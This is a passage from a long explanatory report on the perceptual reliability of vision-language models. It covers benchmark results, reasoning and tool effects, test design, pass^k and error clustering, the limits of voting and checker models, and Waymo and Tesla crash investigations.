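With reasoning switched on, the Chinese model Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. Making the model nearly 60 times larger added less than 8 percentage points. Larger Qwen models also tended to do better in the May 2026 study of cluttered 3D scenes, but even the largest got most of the questions about hidden objects wrong.

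Chen and colleagues conclude that progress may require new architectures or training methods. They argue that models turn pictures into language before reasoning about them, and so lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. This could describe what happens when a model writes out its reasoning, but it can't be literally true of the image encoder, which outputs lists of numbers.

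Letting models draw their answers instead of putting them into words does not seem to be enough to close the gap. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 adapted questions. The best scored 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. These scores are not directly comparable with the others, because a drawn route has to match the correct one exactly.

### Longer reasoning

On BabyVision, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2%, and the version that answers directly scored 19.5%. Results on text are mixed. On SimpleBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points from reasoning, close to the roughly three points Tang found on everyday questions. But DeepSeek R1, a version of DeepSeek's V3 model trained to reason, scored 30.9%, compared with 18.9% for V3. Training a model to reason can evidently help a lot, even if turning reasoning on in a finished model sometimes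 adds little.

Guo and colleagues ran three models on HSS at every level of reasoning effort their makers offer. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points overall, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3. The gains varied by type of question. GPT-6 Astra improved from 39% to 56% on questions about whether objects would fit or work together, but stayed at 22% on questions about what someone could reach.

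In some categories, accuracy fell as effort increased. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra dropped from 64% to 50% between the third and fourth of its five effort levels, then recovered to 56% at the fifth. The category has only 50 questions, and the model answered each one once per level, so the drop is a net change of seven answers and could easily be chance.

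Longer reasoning can't account for most of the improvement between model generations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher than Claude Opus 5 while using half as many reasoning tokens, about 1,500 per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash used more than five times as many tokens as Gemini 3.7 Flash but scored less than 2 points higher.

Seeing more frames of each video helped more than extra reasoning did, at least for the strongest model. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 33.8% with at most 10 frames per clip to 51.7% with up to 500. Three other models gained between 6 and 9 points. Some clips last several minutes, and reasoning cannot recover an event that happened between two frames.

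### Tools

An agent program lets a model run software and use the results to choose its next step. The model can, for example, crop and enlarge part of a photograph or pull extra frames from a video. Guo and colleagues gave four models such programs for 388 of the HSS questions. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with and without the programs.

| Model and program | Without tools | With tools |
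|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4 | 59.3 |

Claude Opus 5 gained more from tools than any model line in the earlier table gained from one new version. Part of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, though, because the two Claude models wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning text in Claude Code as without it. The two OpenAI models wrote at most about twice as much in Codex, so their smaller gains are easier to credit to the tools. A fairer test would give each model the same amount of reasoning with and without tools.

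In one successful case, GPT-6 Astra had to say why a man in a 20-minute film approaches a couple. Without tools, it answered that a woman was looking at him through her opera glasses. With tools, it made a sheet of small, time-stamped frames, found the right moment, enlarged it and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief.

This fits the view that models often have an ability but don't apply it reliably. GPT-6 Astra could recognise a dropped handkerchief and explain why someone might pick one up, but on its first attempt it didn't find the moment when the woman dropped it. With tools, the four models together made 110 errors by overlooking a decisive clue, down from 154, and 147 by mistaking one object or person for another, down from 181.

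The number of depth errors, in which a model treats two things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space, hardly changed, falling from 102 to 101. The tools corrected about a quarter of the original depth errors, so nearly as many new ones must have appeared. The counts are approximate because Claude Opus 5 judged the cause of each error from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer.

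For example, tools led to a worse answer on a question about where a light bulb would land, relative to a man's body, if it fell from the ceiling. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered all three times that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position to within a pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture and found that the line passed through the man's head. It considered but rejected the possibility that the bulb hung further back, and concluded that the bulb would hit him.

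Cropping and measuring can't fix this kind of mistake, since a closer look at a flat picture shows the same overlap in more detail. The picture did contain evidence about depth, because the light on the man's head showed that the bulb was behind him. To test whether the agents lacked a suitable tool, researchers could give them a program that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. If the program doesn't reduce the errors, the models probably have trouble using depth information even when they have it.

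### General ability or practice for a test

The top score on BabyVision rose from 49.7% in January to 68.5% by about June 2026, when LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, a page that collects published results, listed Kimi K2.6 first. Developers may test their models under different conditions, for example with or without tools, so the rise may not be entirely due to better vision.

Practice on similar puzzles could also raise scores. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who optimise models for leaderboards to students cramming for an exam. Five employees of Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, helped write the BabyVision paper, so the company knew early on what kinds of puzzle the test would contain. This is not evidence that the company trained on the test, and any developer could have done so because the questions are public.

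To measure how much such practice can help, Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new puzzles of the same kinds, removed duplicates and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on them, rewarding it for correct answers. After three days of training on eight processors, its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, slightly above that of a version four times its size that had not had this training.

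The benefit didn't extend to every kind of puzzle. Accuracy on choosing the missing part of a flat pattern nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but accuracy on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, even though the practice puzzles included those too. The overall score can therefore rise even when one ability has not improved.

Still, line tracing isn't beyond every model. On one type of question about tangled lines, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, while most other models scored close to zero. There were only about nine such questions, so the exact score is unreliable, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

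Other results suggest a general ability that works only on certain kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, partly by writing each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. It still got almost half of the questions in HSS wrong. Much of the relevant information there, such as how taut a chain looks, is harder to express as rules.

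Success on SimpleBench doesn't carry over fully to pictures either. Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well as people on SimpleBench, which includes questions about social situations, but answered only 34.2% of the social questions in HSS correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. Some of the gap comes from the format, since only SimpleBench is multiple choice, with six options per question. The rest suggests that a model can handle a social situation described in words yet fail to recognise a similar one from faces and gestures.

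### Choosing questions that models fail

If researchers keep only the questions a model fails, their test can make the model look worse than people even when the two are equally good. Suppose a model and a typical person each get 10% of everyday questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A researcher writes 1,000 questions, tries them on the model and keeps only the 100 it fails. On this test, the model scores zero and people score about 90%.

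Building a test from questions that one model got wrong can also create false progress. If the next model also gets 10% of everyday questions wrong, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will score about 90% on the test. The gap will seem to have closed in one generation, even though the error rate on everyday questions hasn't changed. Even the original model would get most of the test questions right on a second attempt if its first mistakes had been random slips.

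SaliTrap, the test with impossible requests, used a strong model to select its questions. SimpleBench may have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the benchmark's makers wanted questions that were easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. Part of the rise in SimpleBench scores since 2024 may therefore have occurred because newer models no longer share the particular weaknesses of older ones.

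HSS appears to avoid this, since Guo and colleagues don't describe discarding any questions because a model had answered them correctly. People wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of human review reduced them to 522. Reviewers rejected many because the answer was directly visible or because people disagreed about it. The question writers could still have favoured topics they expected models to find hard, but the way the test was built doesn't by itself guarantee the gap.

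### Fresh questions for each generation

HSS is now public, so later models may have trained on its questions. Scale Labs has a general rule that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time its maker encounters the questions, but this offers little protection when anyone can download them. Private questions are safer, although testing a commercial model still sends them to the developer's servers.

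A better test would use new questions for each generation of models. Researchers could ask people without access to AI models to write 1,600 questions about situations drawn at random from a long list. Reviewers would remove unclear questions without knowing how any model had answered. The researchers would then randomly divide the remaining questions into four sealed batches and have several people answer each one.

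When a new model came out, the researchers would open one batch and give it to both the new model and its predecessor, with the same amount of reasoning, first without tools and then with them. They would also test an open model whose weights never change. If that model did worse than usual, the batch was probably harder than the others.

With about 400 questions in a batch, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A batch that size is large enough to detect a gain like the one from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, but not a gain of 2 points. Smaller gains would need larger batches or several generations of results.

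After opening a batch, the researchers would publish it and keep using it to test later models. If a later model beat its predecessor by 15 points on the published batch but by only 5 on a sealed one, most of its apparent progress would have come from exposure to the published questions or similar ones. If it gained about 15 points on both, the improvement would be general, at least for everyday situations like those on the list.

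Results from several generations of models would also test the forecast that the gaps are temporary. If the error rate on sealed batches of test questions fell to the human rate, training on those questions could not explain the improvement.

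## From average accuracy to dependable answers

Even a model that made mistakes no more often than people would still make some, and how much they matter depends on how its answers are used. Suppose a shop sells second-hand mugs and asks a model to judge from photographs whether each one is chipped. If the model is right 97% of the time, it gives about 30 wrong answers for every 1,000 mugs. That is good enough if someone handles each mug before posting it, because a wrong answer then wastes a few seconds, but not if a machine automatically throws away every mug the model calls chipped.

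Errors also accumulate when a task depends on many answers. If a task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the whole task goes right only 54% of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that works alone and fails unpredictably. They note that safety engineers set far stricter limits. One industrial standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

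### Right once and right every time

Pass@1 counts a single attempt and pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, while a more lenient measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. Suppose a test has N questions, the model has a probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly, and its attempts are independent. Then:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

pass@k = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_N)^k] / N

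pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ widely in pass^k. Suppose Model A has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten questions, while Model B is always right on nine of them and always wrong on the tenth. Both have a pass@1 of 90%. Over four attempts, Model A has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 65.6%, while Model B scores 90% on both. A user could rely on Model B for nine of the questions but could not be sure of Model A's answer to any of the ten.

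The two measures can differ widely in real models. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical systems such as loaded structures. One agent program running Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. It could solve nearly every task, but three runs of the same task would include at least one failure about 23% of the time.

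Testers have to estimate these figures from a few attempts. If a model succeeds on four attempts out of five, cubing 80% gives a pass^3 of 51%. A better method is to find what share of the possible sets of three attempts contain only successes. Four of the ten sets do, so the estimate is 40%.

Small tests make pass^k especially unstable. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9% on 119 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. When recalculated from random sets of ten positions, the figure was zero about half the time.

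### Google DeepMind's easy exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures this kind of dependability on elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one seed prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models could not search the web or run code.

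To choose topics, Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about elementary AI mistakes, then wrote new seed prompts that each tested a single ability. Each seed had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve without special expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the 321 seeds that met these conditions, 136 ended up in the test.

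As with SaliTrap, this choice of questions means the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. But a prompt could meet the last condition even if models rarely got it wrong. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly, at least one of their 20 combined attempts would still fail 46% of the time. The test therefore probably contains both prompts that exposed a lasting weakness and prompts that a model got wrong only occasionally. The leading models in the results came out after the prompts were chosen, so they could do better on both kinds.

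On single attempts, the five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98%. Faisal lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%. When a model had to get everything in a family right, the top five scored between 80.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) and 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Because the test has only 136 families, GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the test cannot reliably rank models whose scores are close.

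People did worse than the best models on single attempts. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8%, even though at least three of the four raters had answered each seed prompt correctly. This score doesn't show how people would do on whole families, because a person who misreads one question may get all its variations right or may misread them in the same way.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that these mistakes included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so some of this concentration is expected, but the figures imply that models went wrong at least about twice as often on prompts with pictures as on those without. Kelly and colleagues also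 found that extra test-time reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

### How the errors cluster

If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97^4). The top five's average family score is close to that, at 85.8%, but this does not establish that their errors are independent.

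A family score covers 16 answers, because a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly on each of four attempts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news report, also mentions 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer all 16 correctly for only 61.4% of families (0.97^16). GPT-6.2 Astra, at 97.8%, would do so for 70.1%, but it scored 92.4%. Even Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is higher than the 72.4% expected of a model with 98% accuracy and independent errors.

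The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, or an average of 0.35 errors per 16 answers. These errors all fall in the 7.6% of cases where it fails a family, so the average failure contains about 4.6 wrong answers (0.35 / 0.076). If errors were independent, the average would be 1.2.

An average of 4.6 wrong answers could mean that the model fails one prompt on all four attempts and occasionally fails another, which would suggest that it can't handle something specific to one picture. It could also mean that the model fails each of the four prompts a little over a quarter of the time, which would suggest that it has an ability but uses it unreliably. The top five's perfect score on the lenient measure doesn't distinguish between these patterns, since Faisal describes that measure as solving a family at least once, and a model might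 do that while always failing one variation. Results for each prompt would show which pattern is more common.

Some of the clustering could also come from flawed questions, because a wrong official answer makes a correct model fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in them. GPT-6.2 Astra fails the equivalent of about ten families, so two or three debatable official answers would noticeably lower its score.

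Errors cluster even more on some harder tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded on 19.3% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all five times on about 0.03% of tasks and at least once on 66%. Instead, it succeeded all five times on 13.8% and at least once on 28%. The 19.3% average doesn't show that the agent did some tasks dependably and failed most of them on every attempt.

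### Why voting fixes only some errors

Repeating a question helps if the error is random, meaning that a fresh attempt would probably avoid it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether a mug is chipped. If it judges the same photograph three times independently and we take the majority answer, accuracy rises to 97.2%. With five attempts, it rises to 99.1%.

Majority voting makes a systematic error worse. If a shadow makes a chipped mug look intact and the model spots the chip only 20% of the time, a majority of three attempts is right 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five only 5.8%. When a question has more than two possible answers, as in counting, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. But models that miscount an altered animal's legs usually give the same wrong number, the number such animals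 normally have.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives an idea of how much repetition could help. It tests models on 161 tasks involving scientific images, such as reading a measurement from a photograph of a laboratory gel. Each model attempted every task three times, with tools for running code and inspecting the image, and got credit only if it was right all three times. As of 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 103 tasks, or 64%. It led GPT-6 Astra by two tasks, far too few to show that it is better.

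GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63% on all three attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 45%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore right on some attempts and wrong on others for about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. Voting across attempts could correct some of these errors, and Kimi K3.1 Pro made more of them. But voting could not help with the roughly one quarter of tasks that each model failed on all three attempts, because there was no right answer to select.

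Checking the same picture more thoroughly doesn't always help either. In one task, models had to read the molecular weight of a faint protein spot from a scale beside the gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the correct range of 40–50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 looked at the picture 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. Artificial Analysis suggests that the model had measured the spot's printed label and the arrow instead of the spot. If so, each new measurement repeated the original mistake, however precise it was.

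Random and systematic errors may need different remedies. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had three attempts per case to find the causes of faults in computer systems. Switching from a weaker model, Luna, to a stronger one, Sol, mainly reduced random errors. The share of cases solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

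The other kind of error, failing a case on every attempt, was less common when the model could look up further evidence. A model that had to answer in one step failed every attempt on 26% of the cases, compared with 14–16% for two agents that could look things up. A model that never receives crucial evidence will keep missing the same cases, however often it is asked.

### Using one model to check another

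A second model can catch errors that the first would repeat, if the two fail on different questions. Suppose each gets 3% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.09% of questions, or about one in 1,100. If the second model also fails half of the questions that the first one fails, both are wrong on 1.5%, nearly 17 times as many. Each model is 97% accurate in both cases, so accuracy scores alone cannot show whether one model is a good check on the other.

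Models are likely to share some blind spots because many learn from similar web data and most break pictures into patches in similar ways. Every model failed the same three of Tang's everyday questions on every attempt, and Humanity's Sixth Sense found similar causes of error across models. Two models that both expect a dog to have four legs will probably give the same wrong number for a five-legged dog, and their agreement could make the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

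*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a model used as a checker has two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. In the paper's example, 40 of GPT-4's 100 initial plans for stacking blocks were valid.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Given 40 good plans and 60 bad ones, it would approve 38 good plans and 6 bad ones, so 14% of the approved plans would be bad. If 97 of the 100 plans were good, only about 0.3% of the approved plans would be bad. But this assumes that the checker still catches 90% of the bad plans. The few mistakes a strong model makes may be the ones a similar checker misses. If the checker accepted half of them, 1.6% of the approved plans would be bad. Testers should therefore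 measure a checker's false-acceptance rate on mistakes the first model actually makes, rather than on invented errors.

A check that uses different evidence from the model's is less likely to fail when the model does. For example, a second photograph from the side could show a chip that was in shadow in the first. Weighing a box could show that it contains five mugs instead of six, even if every available model miscounts them in the picture.

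### What a clean record proves

A model can answer every test question correctly and still make errors later. If its true error rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a mistake (0.99^300). So after 300 trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

The general version is called the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. It works because a model with a small error rate e has a roughly exp(−n × e) chance of making no mistakes in n trials, and this chance falls to 5% when n × e is about 3.

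To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 trials, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. For a claim of fewer than one catastrophic error per billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without such an error, which would take a single machine more than 340,000 years. Testing alone can't establish a rate that low for a new system.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A shop that photographs the same intact mug 300 times learns very little about chipped ones. Clustered errors cause a similar problem when trials look varied but are closely related. Each model in Humanity's First Exam answered the 544 prompts six times, for a total of 3,264 answers. Since errors cluster by family, it is safer to count the 136 families as the trials. By that count, a model that got every answer right might still fail on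 about 2% of new families of the same kind. Counting each answer as a trial would instead limit its error rate to about 0.1%.

Changing the model or the program around it weakens the evidence further. A record of 300 error-free trials describes the version that was tested, and an update that corrects some errors may introduce others.

### Measuring reliability over time

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more reliable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and handling files. They ran each task five times, and also with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated software faults.

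They used twelve measures. One of them, outcome consistency, converts an agent's success rate p on each task into a score of (2p − 1)², then averages the scores across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1 because its outcomes are just as predictable, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

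Reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Over the two years, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled software faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

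The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers combined their measures, since the overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. They also used only one agent program per test. The newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not show whether later models follow the same pattern.

### Confidence and misperception

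An unreliable model would be easier to use if it flagged its doubtful answers. The shop could then have staff check the mugs with flagged answers and accept the model's answers for the rest.

For this to work, the model's confidence needs two properties. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy. In Scale AI's example, a calibrated model that is right on 50% of questions is 50% confident on average. The second is discrimination, which means that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right about 80% of mugs and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which mugs to check.

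Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a model's average confidence may now be about right while its confidence in a particular answer remains a poor guide to whether that answer is correct.

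Those agents worked mainly with text, and models may find it harder to detect their own misperceptions. Suppose an image encoder produces almost the same visual tokens for a four-legged dog and a five-legged one. The language part has no evidence of the extra leg, and since nearly all dogs have four, high confidence in "four" is reasonable. That confidence would be well calibrated over ordinary photographs of dogs but badly wrong for this one. If the tokens did record the fifth leg, the model could in principle be less confident, although it might still answer "four" because dogs usually have four legs.

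Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal errors, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. This catches random errors but misses those the model repeats every time, as models often do with altered pictures of familiar things. A long explanation isn't a dependable sign of accuracy either, since Grok 4.7 supported its wrong reading of the gel with many measurements.

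Researchers could directly test a model's confidence in its perception with paired pictures, such as the same mug with and without a chip. They would ask the model for an answer and a confidence rating each time, then compare its confidence in right and wrong answers separately for each kind of picture. They should also work out how many errors would remain if people checked the least confident tenth of the answers. If the model were just as confident about the chips it missed as about the intact mugs it judged correctly, checking that tenth would catch few more of the missed chips than checking a tenth at random.

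## Consequences in driving, medicine and robotics

A model that misjudges hidden objects in a test may not cause accidents in a finished product, where other sensors, fixed rules and people who can step in can keep its errors from doing harm. These safeguards can also fail. Driving offers the best public evidence of their successes and failures, because US regulators publish parts of their investigations and require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

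### A child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, gives the fullest official account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to the front of it and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit. It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

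According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Using a computer model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed.

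Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. The model measures reactions only after the child becomes visible, so it ignores whether the car should already have slowed down. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a careful driver would have expected a child to appear. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

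Waymo's own figures suggest that a little more caution could have prevented the collision. When a car brakes at a steady rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over every foot. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking equally hard at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, because 15² is only 225. Waymo's hypothetical attentive human would have slowed from 17 to 14 mph, a fall of 17² − 14² = 93, so a human driver who had already slowed to 9 mph would also have stopped in time (9² = 81).

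These calculations use approximate speeds, but they show that the result depends on which human driver Waymo chooses for comparison. Its car did much better than an attentive driver travelling at 17 mph would have, but worse than one who had slowed to 9 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would have covered in about two seconds. NHTSA said it would examine whether the car kept to posted limits and showed appropriate caution.

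Neither investigation has produced a public finding. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from November, mentions NHTSA's investigation but no outcome.

By Waymo's account, the car had no trouble recognising the girl. It is still unclear whether it should have allowed for someone it could not yet detect. The tests of hidden objects raise a similar question, but the car's task is easier than naming what is behind a laptop, because it only has to treat a child as likely enough to justify slowing down.

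### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had failed to do so. Two months later, Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or slowed for the buses, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars wrongly identified them as being in a bus's way.

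This was a failure of reasoning more than of recognition. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually sensible, but not while children are boarding. Waymo changed the software to prioritize remaining stopped, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

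The car sent the right question to a human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. The NTSB has not said why. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights or answered too quickly. Either way, referring a doubtful case to a human removes the error only if the human can see enough to correct it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the software fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

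The rate of violations could have fallen after the fix even though most of them came later, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the fix when NHTSA opened its inquiry. Outsiders would need the number of incidents before and after the fix, and how often the cars met stopped buses in each period, to calculate the rate. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the problem.

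Waymo has had trouble with other temporary changes to the road. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a June recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A closed ramp is a familiar place with one important change, like the altered pictures that mislead vision-language models, though the two failures may have different causes.

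### When cameras fail without warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies only on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises concerns about FSD in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

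A late warning leaves the driver little time to act. At 60 mph, a car travels 88 feet every second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react will have gone 132 feet before touching the brake. The driver is supposed to check the cameras independently, but in practice may depend on the cameras' software to know when a check is needed. Drivers can notice glare for themselves, but in its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene.

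NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and was still gathering evidence in July. In its letter, the agency asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded. A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes among about 2.4 million vehicles, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and a rate would also require the number of miles driven in poor visibility.

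### What other sensors can and cannot add

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so a reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has made a round trip to a surface about 100 feet away. A camera system has to infer distance from the picture. Lidar also works in the dark, but fog and dust scatter its pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better. Radar can also measure an object's speed directly from the change in the waves' frequency, but it gives only a coarse outline.

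Because these sensors have different weaknesses, one can often detect what another misses. A second camera facing the same low sun adds much less. Lidar or radar might have helped in crashes like the Tesla crashes NHTSA is investigating, if the car's software combined the signals sensibly. The software would have to determine, for example, whether a radar echo on an apparently empty road came from a stationary car or a metal sign.

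None of these sensors can reliably detect a child behind an SUV. If the car detected her before she walked out of view, tracking software can keep a record of her and estimate where she will come out. At 3 mph she would move about 4 feet in a second, but she could stop or turn back, so the estimate becomes less certain the longer she is hidden. Tracking would probably have helped little in Santa Monica, where the girl had been sitting inside another vehicle.

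That leaves slowing down. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

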